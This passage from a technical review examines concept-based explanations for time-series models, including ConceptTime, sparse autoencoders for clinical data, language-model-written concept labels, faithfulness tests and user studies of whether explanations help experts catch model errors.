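| Five sleep stages, from an EEG | 78.2% | 71.4% | 85.9% |
| Average of ten other datasets | 71.8% | 59.8% | 75.4% |

ConceptTime did better than every other interpretable method, but on every task except the seizure one it was 4 to 8 points less accurate than the best black box. The seizure task is also the easiest, since always answering "no seizure" would be right about 80 per cent of the time.

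ConceptTime needs few labels for that task. With 1 per cent of the labels, it reached 97.9 per cent in the main experiment. In a separate comparison where every method received the same labelled examples, it reached 96.6 per cent, ahead of the best competitor's 95.3. But in the same comparison on movements, it reached only 65.7 per cent, against 86.3 for MiniRocket, a fast black-box classifier.

### What the 45-point gap measures

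The paper's most striking result comes from an experiment that changed only the statistics describing each segment and kept the segments and the number of concepts fixed.

| Statistics used | Movements | Seizures | Sleep stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the raw signal | 42.7% | 94.6% | 59.0% |
| Forecaster's average prediction and variance, and segment length | 87.7% | 96.4% | 74.4% |
| The same, plus the shape of the errors and the timing of surprise | 85.7% | 98.0% | 74.8% |

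The forecaster's statistics beat raw shape by 45 points on the movement data, 15.4 points on sleep stages, and 1.8 points on seizures.

ConceptTime's developers conclude that the classes differ in how far the signal deviates from the prediction, not in the shape of the waveform. The movement result doesn't support this well, because the winning statistics describe the forecaster's predictions rather than the signal's departure from them. A good forecaster's average prediction stays close to the signal's average level, which indicates how the phone is tilted and so helps to distinguish lying from standing. Jutte and colleagues also found that level was among the most important components for recognising movements. The shape statistics, such as dominant frequency and skewness, don't include level. Much of the gap between the two versions may therefore arise because only one had the level of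 each channel. When the developers added the statistics about errors and surprise, accuracy on movements fell by two points.

Surprise helped more with seizures, raising accuracy from 96.4 to 98.0 per cent. Two other ways of placing the cuts gave results within 1.8 points on all three datasets, so using surprise to place them made little difference. A fairer test of the main idea would compare ConceptTime with the same system using the raw average and variance of each channel.

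### A warning that no concept fits

Any clustering method assigns a new segment to some concept, even if the segment is unlike anything in the training data. ConceptTime therefore also calculates how far each segment is from its nearest concept. If a recording has K segments with distances d₁ to d_K, and τ is the median distance in the training data, its fidelity score is:

F = exp[−(d₁ + … + d_K) / (Kτ)]

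A recording whose segments all lie at concept centres scores 1. If they all lie at the median distance, the score is e⁻¹, or 0.37, and at three times that distance it is 0.05. A score of 0.37 is therefore typical, but a user might mistake it for a 37 per cent chance of being right.

Only the fidelity score shows when a segment is far from every concept in the vocabulary. The classifier can't detect this, because degrees of membership depend only on the differences between distances. A segment at distances 1 and 3 from two concepts has the same membership as one at distances 11 and 13, so the classifier treats them alike and may be equally confident about both.

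A person could use this to decide when to disregard an explanation. Suppose a monitor labels a stretch of EEG "rhythmic discharge" because that is the nearest of 16 concepts, but the distance is five times the median. The monitor could replace the label with "no known pattern fits" and refer the recording to a specialist. Checking each segment separately would be better, because the average can hide one unusual segment. If nine segments lie at the median distance and one at five times the median, the recording still scores 0.25.

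The score detected artificial damage very well. When the developers added noise to the movement recordings, its AUROC for telling damaged recordings from clean ones rose from 0.864 with mild noise to 0.992 with strong noise. The AUROC for the classifier's own confidence stayed near chance.

It worked much less well on a real change in operating conditions. The developers trained ConceptTime to detect bearing faults under one condition and tested it under another, for all 12 ordered pairs of four conditions. The AUROC for recognising the unfamiliar condition averaged 0.666, compared with 0.528 for the classifier's confidence, and varied widely between pairs. A threshold low enough to flag 95 per cent of the unfamiliar recordings would also have flagged 72 per cent of the familiar ones, and an engineer would soon ignore a warning with so many false alarms. Yet some of the changes were serious.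 Without retraining, accuracy ranged from 98.6 per cent for one pair to 29.6 per cent for another.

The fidelity score is also a poor guide to whether a particular prediction is right. On the seizure data, the developers ranked predictions by fidelity and by the classifier's confidence, and measured how well each ranking put correct predictions ahead of errors. Confidence did much better, with an excess error over a perfect ranking of 0.0012, compared with 0.0103 for fidelity. A monitor could sensibly use fidelity to decide whether to show the concepts and confidence to decide whether to show the prediction.

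A high fidelity score means only that the signal resembles something in the training data. If loose electrodes were common in that data, the model may have learned a concept for them, and a new recording with a loose electrode will then score high. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* warns that treating high fidelity as evidence of correctness could falsely reassure people.

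### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder allows several concepts to be present at once. It rewrites an input as a few active features from a large set, then tries to restore the input from those features alone. Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, give the basic objective. If x is the input, c the list of feature values and g the decoder that restores the input, training minimises:

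‖x − g(c)‖² + η × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and η is the penalty for each feature used. Suppose five features leave an error of 4.0 and ten leave an error of 3.2. With η = 0.2, the totals are 5.0 and 5.2, so training results in five features. With η = 0.1, they are 4.5 and 4.2, so it results in ten. The number of concepts in an explanation therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of η. Some autoencoders have no penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the largest features.

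Researchers who study language models usually apply this method to a model's internal activity. TimeSAE applies it to the signal itself and needs only the model's outputs, so it also works with commercial forecasters available only over the internet. Features that restore the signal well may not reflect what the model uses, so Oublal and colleagues add a term that penalises any difference between the model's outputs for the original and restored signals. Two more terms train the features to behave consistently when recombined and to predict how the output would change if a concept changed.

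On synthetic signals with known answers, the full objective scored 0.741 (area under the precision-recall curve) at identifying the relevant parts. Reconstruction and sparsity alone scored 0.521, and removing only the term for the model's output gave 0.531. However, the paper reports the same 0.741, and the same faithfulness score of 2.12, for a test on energy data, so one of the two results may be a copying error.

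### Two dictionaries of clinical features

Two clinical studies trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of models. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) took a model that reads coded hospital events in order and rewrote its 384 internal numbers as 3,072 features, with 16 active at a time. In the first layer, 45.7 per cent of the features responded to just one code. Six layers later, the average feature responded to about 30 codes. One of these deeper features was the strongest single predictor of death, and it responded mostly to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a raised white cell count and electrolyte replacement.

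But only 21 per cent of the features recurred when the team retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, and they advise treating individual features as illustrations. The features also lost information. When used to predict death from the first 48 hours of intensive care records at one hospital, they reached an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.914 for the model's original internal numbers and 0.864 for a simple count of codes. On a second dataset the loss was small, with 0.871 for the features and 0.880 for the original numbers. The features appeared to do better than the original numbers on complete records, but those records include events that nearly reveal the outcome, such as orders for comfort care.

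Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, built more structure into the features. They used 48-hour intensive care records from 28,626 stays in one dataset and 46,140 in another, with more than 130 variables such as blood pressure, laboratory results and drugs. Each of their 1,280 features combines a few variables and has up to four time windows in which it can be active. The method has four steps:

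1. Arrange a trained model's internal numbers in a grid, by hour and by variable.
2. Train the autoencoder to restore the grid from 128 active windows per patient.
3. Train a second network to select the windows that account for the model's prediction.
4. Have a language model name each feature that is active in more than 1 per cent of patients.

The third step is necessary because a model may represent something without using it. To test the selection, Yeo and colleagues removed concepts from the restored grid and ran the rest of the model on it. Removing the 26 concepts ranked most important changed the predicted risk of death by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 when they removed 26 selected concepts in random order.

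During training, a penalty encouraged each feature to draw its variables from one organ system. This made the concepts easier to read but less faithful to the model on the team's main measure. With the penalty, 91.9 per cent of features had at least two main variables from the same system, compared with 36.9 per cent without it. Removing the penalty raised the faithfulness score from 0.149 to 0.184. The model evidently groups variables across organ systems more than the features trained with the penalty show.

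### Variables that don't belong and values nobody measured

Yeo and colleagues report problems even in the features they chose as examples. The feature labelled "Severe Metabolic Acidosis" combines low blood carbon dioxide and a negative base excess, which both fit the label, with NPH insulin, a diabetes drug. The researchers can't tell whether insulin appears there because diabetic patients have more severe acidosis or because of an accident of the training data.

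Another feature, "Sustained Hemodynamic Stability", combines the two blood pressure readings with NT-proBNP, a blood test for heart strain. The test has a weight of 0.18 in the feature, but none of the example patients had taken it. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the model may have inferred the missing value from other measurements, but acknowledge that nobody can check this against the patient's record. In their formula, a variable without measurements adds nothing to how active the feature is, so the weight may mean very little for these patients. A clinician who saw NT-proBNP listed in the explanation could easily assume that a normal result had contributed to the low predicted risk.

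Similarly, the variables in "Sustained Normal Temperature" include an antibiotic and a type of white blood cell, but the records contain so few entries for either that the feature effectively measures only temperature. The label therefore describes the feature more accurately than the list of variables does.

### What a language model adds to a label

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote these labels from each feature's three main variables, examples of patients in whom the feature was most active, and its association with death. Four experienced clinicians then rated 30 of the labels, using the same information. Their average ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5, but they often disagreed with one another. At least one clinician considered 6 of the 30 labels misleading. A common fault was naming a cause that the variables could not establish, such as "Cardiogenic Shock" when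 they showed only shock.

The ratings probably make the labels look better than they are. The clinicians saw patients in whom the feature was highly active, so they could recognise a label that didn't fit those patients but not one that was too broad. If 100 patients have an acute kidney injury and the feature is active in only 30 of them, all the examples would fit the label "acute kidney injury", yet the feature would miss 70 per cent of cases. Barbiero and colleagues' definition of a concept suggests a better test. A clinician who hasn't seen the feature would decide which of a new set of patients the label describes, and researchers would compare the answers with the patients in whom the feature is active.

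The prompt may also have influenced the labels, because it stated how strongly the feature was associated with death and which of the example patients had died. Given this information, a language model may produce a graver name than the measurements justify. A clinician would then read the name as a reason for the predicted risk, although it partly restates the outcome.

Labels can misdescribe features, as a comparison with an ordinary sparse autoencoder shows. The autoencoder's ten most important features were active in every patient, but the language model still gave each a specific name. For one patient, the labels included both "stable vital signs" and "hypotension requiring vasopressors". The labels seemed to describe the patients used as examples rather than what the features responded to.

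Labels also have a large effect on how good an explanation appears. Yeo and colleagues had a language model write short explanations of predictions, based either on their labelled concepts or on the individual measurements that Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, ranked highest. A second language model judged which explanation in each of 50 pairs expressed clinical concepts better. The concept-based version won 33 to 15, with two ties. Without the labels, it won only 24 to 23, with three ties. When the language model first grouped the attribution method's measurements under its own headings for each patient, the attribution-based version won 39 to 11. Most of the advantage therefore came from fluent labels, which a language model can produce for almost any list of measurements.

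### Letting experts choose between names

A developer could show experts several candidate names for each concept instead of a single label. For the shock feature, the candidates might be "shock", "cardiogenic shock", "septic shock" and "none of these". A clinician who saw that the variables couldn't establish a cause would choose "shock". Yeo and colleagues' raters could mark down the label "Cardiogenic Shock" but couldn't replace it. The option "none of these" is essential because some features may have no clinical meaning, and without it experts would have to give those features a clinical name anyway.

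The amount of work depends on the method. ConceptTime's 8 to 32 concepts would take an expert an afternoon. Yeo and colleagues' main dictionary has 479 features that are active in more than 1 per cent of patients, so an expert given four candidate names for each feature would have to read 1,916 names. Developers could begin with the features that most often influence predictions. They would have to repeat the work after retraining, at least for features that had changed.

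Experts can also choose a concept first, then look for it in the learned features. TimeSAE lets users provide examples of the concept, then trains a classifier to recognise it from those features. This ensures that the name means what the expert intended, but it brings back the need for examples and can't reveal a concept that nobody thought of.

The effect of an expert's choice also depends on whether it comes before or after the model is trained. Choosing the more sensible of Wu and colleagues' two models, which grouped clinical measurements differently, would change what a hospital uses to make predictions, whereas choosing a more sensible name for a feature of an existing model changes only the description. If the feature responds to insulin as well as acidosis, naming it "acidosis" makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful. The interface should therefore keep the odd variable,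 insulin, visible next to the chosen name.

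## How the explanations are evaluated

Renaming a feature can make an explanation more plausible but less faithful, so researchers need to test the two properties separately. Developers can test faithfulness without recruiting participants, but plausibility depends on how the explanation looks to people. An explanation with both properties may still not help an expert reject a wrong prediction, so researchers also need experiments that test whether explanations help people verify predictions.

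### Planting a concept in the signal

Developers can plant known patterns in synthetic signals, as Holzapfel and colleagues did, and check whether an explanation points to where the patterns were planted. Oublal and colleagues used a published collection of such signals. In some, the class depends on how two rising or falling stretches are arranged, and in others on a quiet stretch in a noisy signal.

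*CENDRe* uses four synthetic datasets, which cover local shapes, frequency bands, patterns in one of two channels, and confounders. It also counts the absence of a pattern as a concept. If only one class contains a square pulse, a model can recognise the other class by the missing pulse, and an explanation that finds this should get credit.

A method can pass this test without examining the model. For example, a method that always marks the most unusual stretch of a signal would mark the quiet stretch in each of the noisy recordings and score perfectly, even if the model's weights were random. Repeating the test with a scrambled model would reveal this, because the score of a method that depends on the model should fall sharply.

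The test can also penalise a faithful explanation. If pasting in the pattern leaves a small jump at its edge, the model may learn the jump and ignore the rest. An explanation that marks only the jump would then describe the model correctly but be scored as wrong against the developers' records. Holzapfel and colleagues describe their own synthetic experiments as a sanity check, and such results can support little more than that.

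### Deleting a concept

In a deletion test, developers remove the concepts that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) reviews how developers of image methods remove concepts. Some paint the relevant pixels grey, some replace them with plausible scenery, and some mask them. Others set part of the model's weights, or the concept's own value, to zero. Scores from these procedures are hard to compare.

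The result of a deletion test can depend on how the concept is removed. For example, a monitor might always raise an alarm when the heart rate is zero, but otherwise base its prediction on breathing alone. If a developer removes "heart rate level" by setting it to zero, the predicted risk jumps from 0.1 to 1, which makes the concept look very important. If the developer instead substitutes another living patient's heart rate, the prediction doesn't change. An explanation that wrongly names heart rate as the reason for an ordinary prediction would therefore pass the test that uses zero and fail the one that uses a substitute.

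Kumar and Ahuja don't use deletion tests because they consider them unreliable, mainly because deletion can produce unrealistic inputs, which are also a problem for C-SHAP and ConceptCF. They cite work in which researchers altered a model's responses to such inputs to hide its dependence on an undesirable feature. But abandoning deletion altogether may go too far. Yeo and colleagues compared removal in ranked order with removal in random order. Damage common to all removals affected both results, so the comparison is more informative than the size of a single drop.

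### Agreement between repeated explanations

Researchers can also test whether an explanation still holds after the model is retrained. In the atrial fibrillation study described earlier, several results for concept vectors did not hold. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues instead kept one image model fixed and changed the labelled examples used to define the concepts.

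Researchers fitted two vectors for each of 32 concepts, such as "box" and "ceiling", one from each of two photo collections. The classifiers behind the vectors worked well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88 for the two collections. But the average cosine similarity between each concept's two vectors was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The researchers also tested a simpler method, which explained the prediction "hockey arena" by a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard when it used one collection, and by a plaything and a road when it used the other.

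Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept examples that resemble the model's training data. This is a reason to be careful with public ECG collections. Examples of "irregular rhythm" recorded in another country's hospitals and on different machines may produce a concept vector that has little to do with how the model represents irregular rhythms in local patients.

They also checked whether a concept is easier to recognise than the class it explains. If a network can recognise bedrooms more easily than beds, it probably doesn't recognise bedrooms by first finding the bed. Median normalised average precision, their measure of recognition, was 7.6 per cent for concepts in the most commonly used image collection and 37.5 per cent for the scenes those concepts explained. This casts doubt on the explanations but doesn't disprove them, because several weak cues together can support a confident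 prediction.

Agreement across retrainings is the easiest of these tests to pass with explanations that don't reflect what the model learned. For example, a monitor that printed "irregular rhythm" next to every atrial fibrillation alarm would give the same explanation after every retraining, regardless of how the model had changed.

### Rebuilding the output from the concepts

Kumar and Ahuja propose a more direct test. If the concepts and their importances explain a prediction, a simple calculation should recover the prediction from them. They call this calculation a surrogate. Let h be the model's internal numbers in its final layer, P(h; Vᵢ)ₖ the strength of concept k among the concepts Vᵢ found for class i, and αᵢₖ the importance of that concept. The surrogate's score for class i is:

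ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ P(h; Vᵢ)ₖ

Kumar and Ahuja keep the surrogate this simple because it stands for the reasoning a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the output. They compare its raw scores with the model's, then convert both to probabilities and calculate the error:

D = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

Suppose a model gives atrial fibrillation a probability of 0.70, atrial flutter 0.20 and normal rhythm 0.10, while the surrogate gives 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. Both rank fibrillation first, but D is ½ (0.27 + 0.18 + 0.09) = 0.27. A clinician who relied on the surrogate's probabilities would not learn that the model gave flutter a probability of 0.20.

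To test the measure itself, Kumar and Ahuja started with a perfect explanation, made of the weights in an image model's final layer. They replaced the importances with random numbers, then did the same to the concept directions.

| Explanation | Same top class as the model | Rank correlation of all classes | Probability error D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 97.5% | 0.13 | 0.862 |
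| Random importances and directions | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.883 |

With random importances, the surrogate still chose the model's top class 97.5 per cent of the time, although nearly everything else was wrong. A developer who reported only that figure could present a largely invented explanation as almost perfectly faithful. Two older measures did worse. One ignores importances, so it gave a perfect score even when they were random. The other trains a small network, which matched the model's top class 9.0 per cent of the time for the perfect explanation and 97.6 per cent for the fully random one, probably because the network can learn the answer from almost any input.

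Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover concepts in images, with five concepts per output. A sparse autoencoder was the most faithful, with a probability error of 0.195. ICE matched the top class in 98.9 per cent of cases but had a probability error of 0.628. In a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, the surrogate built from the sparse autoencoder differed from the model's own estimate by 3.67 years on average.

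The test disadvantages methods that find concepts separately for each class, because it also applies those concepts to images of every other class. That seems too strict if the user only wants to know why the model chose atrial fibrillation, but fair if the user wants to know how close the alternatives were. The test also covers only the final layer. Earlier layers would require a different surrogate, because the calculations that follow them are not a simple weighted sum.

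An explanation can reproduce every output and still mislead people. The surrogate uses only the concept directions, so swapping the labels "irregular rhythm" and "electrode noise" wouldn't change the score. The surrogate can also score well using a concept that only correlates with the one the model uses. If every patient in the test data with a long QT interval also has a wide QRS complex, an explanation based on the interval could reproduce the outputs of a model that uses only the complex.

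Models with a concept bottleneck still need to be tested for faithfulness because of leakage, where the concept values carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. ConceptTS, for example, forecasts from its concepts, but giving it the correct concept labels made its forecasts worse. Kumar and Ahuja are therefore too optimistic when they write that building the explanation into the model removes the need for this test.

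### Asking people what they prefer

The easiest study to run with people is to show them two explanations and ask which is better. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues did this in *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020) with 455 people recruited online, who did not need expertise in machine learning. They collected 4,970 answers about images, text, audio and ECGs. For ECGs, participants chose explanations that showed similar training examples in 84.8 per cent of the comparisons that included them, and chose the best heatmap method in 42.0 per cent of its comparisons.

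Jeyakumar and colleagues noticed that heatmaps sometimes highlighted flat sections of an ECG instead of the heartbeat's spikes, and they suggest this made the heatmaps less popular. But if the model did rely on a flat section, the heatmap was faithful, and participants marked it down for revealing a fault in the model. An expert trying to catch errors would want that explanation. Participants could also prefer a pair of textbook heartbeats with the right label, even if those examples had no connection to the model.

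In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, several reviewers objected to the study's design. Two questioned whether people without medical training could judge explanations of ECGs. One recommended asking participants to guess whether the model was right and adding a comparison group that received no explanations, which would have come much closer to measuring error detection.

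### Learning two classes from prototypes

Obermair, Fuchs and colleagues (2022), in *Example or Prototype?*, replaced preference with a task that has right and wrong answers. They define a concept as explanatory data with all the properties people need to make the same decisions as the model. Their explanations are prototypes, artificial signals that they construct as follows:

1. Condense the signals with an autoencoder.
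2. Group the condensed signals with k-means.
3. Decode each cluster centre into an artificial signal, which becomes a prototype.
4. Run the original model on the prototypes to label them.

The autoencoder minimises:

L = R + λ_C C + λ_S S

R is the average squared error of the restored signals. C penalises restored signals that the original model would classify differently, and S penalises cluster centres that resemble one another. For time series, both weights were 1. The autoencoder needs the model's outputs but not its internal values, so it works with any classifier.

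Obermair and colleagues compared these prototypes with two alternatives. The first was a set of real recordings closest to the centres of clusters in the classifier's internal numbers. The second was a set of model-specific prototypes from a separate network, which learns to classify signals by their distance from its own prototypes. Participants who saw the model-specific prototypes were therefore learning from a different model, whose accuracy on heartbeats averaged 79.7 per cent, compared with 84.0 per cent for the main classifier.

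The team defined two measures. Representability compares which signals are neighbours before and after condensing. The probability that signal n would pick signal j as its neighbour is:

p(j | n) = exp(−‖xₙ − xⱼ‖² / 2σₙ²) / Σₖ≠ₙ exp(−‖xₙ − xₖ‖² / 2σₙ²)

With q(j | n) as the same probability for the condensed signals, the score is:

φ = Σₙ Σⱼ p(j | n) log [p(j | n) / q(j | n)]

A score of 0 means condensing preserved all the neighbour relations. If a signal has two possible neighbours with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and condensing changes these to 0.5 and 0.5, that signal adds 0.37 to the score. Obermair and colleagues' method had the lowest (best) score on all 12 datasets. When they compared the original signals with the final prototypes or examples instead, their method was best on six datasets.

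The formula for representability doesn't include the model's output, so it measures how well the concepts reflect the data, not whether they are faithful to the model. An autoencoder trained without using the classifier could score very well.

Receptivity measures how well people can apply the concepts. If ŷₙ is the model's label for a new signal and s(xₙ) is the label that a person gives after seeing the concepts, then:

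r = (1/N) Σₙ 1[ŷₙ = s(xₙ)]

The bracket equals 1 when the person's label matches the model's and 0 when it doesn't. By this formula, people score for agreeing with the model even when it is wrong, which is almost the opposite of detecting its errors. If the model classifies 84 of 100 heartbeats correctly, a cardiologist who got all 100 right would score 84 per cent, while someone who copied the model's label every time would score 100 per cent. The paper also describes the answers as "correct", so it is not entirely clear whether the team scored them against the model's labels or the true ones.

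The participants were 75 students and research staff who worked on safety-critical systems. Each survey used one kind of explanation and asked people to classify 15 heartbeats as normal or ischaemic (from a heart getting too little blood) and 15 noisy artificial signals that resembled machine readings. Participants could refer to the labelled concepts, two per class, throughout. The team kept only each person's first survey and removed anyone who got fewer than 15 of the 30 answers right, which left 73 people and 2,190 answers.

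| Concepts shown | Heartbeats | Artificial signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obermair and colleagues' prototypes | 75.8% | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| Real examples | 68.1% | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Model-specific prototypes | 64.3% | 70.1% | 67.2% |

The advantage over real examples was smaller among participants with no machine learning experience (78.1 against 75.7 per cent). On the artificial signals, these participants did slightly better with real examples. Obermair and colleagues suggest that some of the prototypes looked too different from the noisy signals people had to classify.

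The results are also less certain than the paper's confidence intervals suggest. The intervals treat 30 answers from one person as if they came from 30 people, and they are too narrow even for 2,190 independent answers. Judging by the separate intervals for developers and other users, about 27 people saw the new prototypes and 23 saw each alternative. With those numbers, the paper's own formula gives 79.3 ± 2.8 per cent for the new prototypes and 73.8 ± 3.3 per cent for real examples, so the intervals overlap slightly. If answers from the same person had a correlation of just 0.05, the 95 per cent interval for the 5.5-point difference would run from about −1 to 12 points.

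Practice mattered about as much as the kind of explanation. People who took another survey improved by 6.8 per cent on heartbeats and 5.1 per cent on artificial signals. Removing people who scored below 15 may have hidden some failures, since the concepts might have misled some of them.

The study had no group without explanations. Such a group could only have guessed, because the concepts were the participants' only information about what the classes looked like. A more useful comparison would have been a group shown a few randomly chosen recordings from each class. The study suggests that smooth prototypes may teach two classes better than a few real recordings do. It didn't ask participants to find the model's errors.

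### Recognising how a forecaster behaves

Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, came somewhat closer to verification by testing whether people could recognise a particular model's behaviour. Their method shows users short stretches of signal that illustrate how the model behaves in different situations. It scores stretches for a strong trend, values outside the normal range or a sudden change of slope, then picks high-scoring ones that differ from those already picked. These scores resemble concepts, but users see only the chosen stretches.

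In a test on synthetic signals with four kinds of planted event, six examples selected by INSIGHTS covered all four kinds. ProtoDash, a general method for selecting representative examples, covered three, and random selection covered one. The default INSIGHTS scores depend on the signal, not on the model's errors, so this test wouldn't show whether a summary reveals that a model fails during calm stretches.

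The user study involved 103 people, recruited mainly among science and engineering students. Each saw six examples of a stock-price model that predicted the previous price plus random noise, then picked the model's forecast from three candidates in each of four questions. The average score was 0.77 for the 49 people with INSIGHTS summaries and 0.68 for the 54 with ProtoDash summaries, where guessing would give 0.33. The difference came mostly from the two harder questions and could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Participants with INSIGHTS summaries also rated their explanations as more complete and the task as less demanding.

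This knowledge could help people verify predictions, since someone who realises that a model mostly repeats yesterday's price can expect it to miss a sudden fall. But participants weren't asked to use it to accept or reject a forecast, and the study had no group without summaries.

Eini Porat and colleagues also interviewed three intensive care clinicians about a model that predicted heart rates. The clinicians saw INSIGHTS, ProtoDash and random summaries in varying order. INSIGHTS prompted the widest range of comments. One clinician noticed that the model relied heavily on the last three measurements, which matched how its developers had set it up. In this small study, well-chosen examples helped an expert discover how the model worked.

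The clinicians called the model "good" and trustworthy whichever summary they saw, including the random one, which rarely gave them any insight. They also said they would need more information, such as which inputs had mattered, to understand a specific prediction.

### How many concepts people can use

A faithful explanation may need more concepts than people can check. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online, showed them a photograph and a list of concepts, and asked them to mark which concepts were present. An explanation then combined the marked concepts into a score for each of four scenes, and participants guessed which scene the model had predicted.

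| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | Not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The team concluded that explanations should have at most 32 concepts. This limit is not firm, because they did not test recognition with longer lists. It rests largely on another question, in which participants weighed simplicity against correctness. In that question, 82 per cent of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 per cent chose 64. Recognition had already dropped by more than ten points between 8 and 16 concepts, so a monitor that needs careful checking should probably show fewer than 32.

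An expert who reads heart traces every day may manage more concepts than a novice looking at photographs, but could hardly manage the 1,240 values in a ConceptTS forecast. The developer could show only the most influential values, but would then have to test whether they still account for the prediction. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, some methods became more faithful and then levelled off, while others barely improved or got worse.

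Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which the explanation led to the model's actual output, so participants never saw an explanation that contradicted the prediction. Recognizing concepts still matters for verification, because a clinician who overlooks four in ten concepts on a trace can't reliably tell when the model has named one that isn't there.

### Concept bottlenecks with people in the loop

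In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had people work with concept bottleneck models that could be wrong. The tasks involved blackjack and skin disease, so the results may not carry over to time series.

In the blackjack study, 104 people played with advice from one of two models, whose test accuracies were 98.9 and 81.3 per cent. Some saw only the suggested move, and others also saw concepts such as the total of their cards. With the better model, participants who saw concepts made the right move 91.0 per cent of the time, compared with 84.6 per cent for those who didn't. With the worse model, the figures were 81.4 and 78.1 per cent. Participants who saw concepts also agreed more often with the model's advice, whichever model they had.

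The evidence for this improvement is weak. The p-value of 0.042 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The model is right 98.9 per cent of the time, so a player who makes the right move nearly always agrees with it. Yet participants without explanations were right in 84.6 per cent of cases and agreed with the model in only 79.8 per cent. Different ways of averaging may explain some of the gap.

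In the skin study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images. The model was right about seven of the images and displayed 22 clinical concepts that participants could adjust. Seven participants made a total of 93 changes, but only 14 of these changed the model's diagnosis. In both studies, participants' corrections often made the concepts more accurate without making the model's output more accurate. The simulated corrections that Koh and colleagues used when they introduced these models had better results.

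The doctors were right 78.3 per cent of the time, but the study had no group without explanations to compare them with. Furby and colleagues argue that adjusting concepts helped doctors calibrate their trust, because they then agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6 per cent of the time, close to its accuracy of 70 per cent. But the similarity between these rates doesn't show that doctors agreed with the model when it was right. A doctor who agrees with seven out of ten diagnoses may have accepted the seven right ones, or four right ones and all three wrong ones.

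### An experiment that would test verification

A proper test would use people who do the task at work, such as cardiologists for heart traces or sleep scorers for EEGs. They would accept or reject real outputs of a trained model, including its errors. Researchers would randomly assign them to see each prediction alone, with its concepts, or with misleading concepts.

Researchers also need to know what each expert would have concluded without help, because experts may adapt their reading to a prediction they have already seen. In *Painting the black box white* (2022), some ECG readers recorded a diagnosis before they saw the simulated AI's advice, while others saw the advice first. All of them could revise their answer after reading the AI's explanation. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), 14 physicians thought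 aloud as they examined a heartbeat classifier. When shown scores for the importance of individual features, they often changed their first assessment and looked for details to justify a wrong prediction. Similar heartbeats from the training data helped them more than the scores did in judging whether the model was reliable.

Accurate models make few errors, and researchers may not know what caused them. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) solved this problem with a model trained on an incomplete sample. The researchers compared it with a model trained on all the data, identified the ranges where the two differed most, and tested whether participants could find these weak spots. For an ECG study, researchers could leave patients with bundle branch block out of the training data. They would then know where to expect errors, and the model itself would still produce them.

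The group with misleading concepts would show whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the average error in the final test was 2.52 for people who received useful explanations, 2.87 for those who received none, and 3.05 for those who received empty, "placebic" ones. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice session, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference.

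*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) used a similar control for image models, giving one group heatmaps that contained no information about the classifier. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same design with 1,150 participants, reports that people given these heatmaps were worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than people given no explanation.

Misleading concepts for time series are easy to produce. *TSQueryBench* (2026) contains 500 synthetic signals, each with three explanations: one correct, one partly correct with altered numbers, and one plausible but wrong, which may give the wrong position or reverse a trend. Researchers built the explanations to test language models as judges, but they could use the same method with experts, who can detect such errors by looking at the signal.

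A harder control would use explanations that name a concept present in the signal but not used by the model. Experts couldn't tell from the trace that the model hadn't used it. If they made equally good decisions with these explanations and with faithful ones, faithfulness would have made no difference to how well they did that task, as we would expect from Fok and Weld's argument.

Researchers would compare each group with the group that saw only predictions. Several outcomes are possible:

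| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Only correct concepts improve error detection | Experts use what the explanation contains |
| Correct and misleading concepts both improve it | Any explanation makes experts look more carefully |
| Both make experts accept more outputs, right or wrong | The presence of an explanation is persuasive |
| Correct concepts help only when the model misread the signal | Experts can check the concept but not whether the prediction follows |

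Researchers would have to separate two kinds of error, because an average over both could show no effect even if explanations helped with one and did harm with the other. If a monitor explains its prediction by reporting a prolonged QT interval that is actually normal, the explanation contains an error the clinician can catch. If the interval really is prolonged but bundle branch block accounts for it, the same explanation may make the wrong prediction more convincing.

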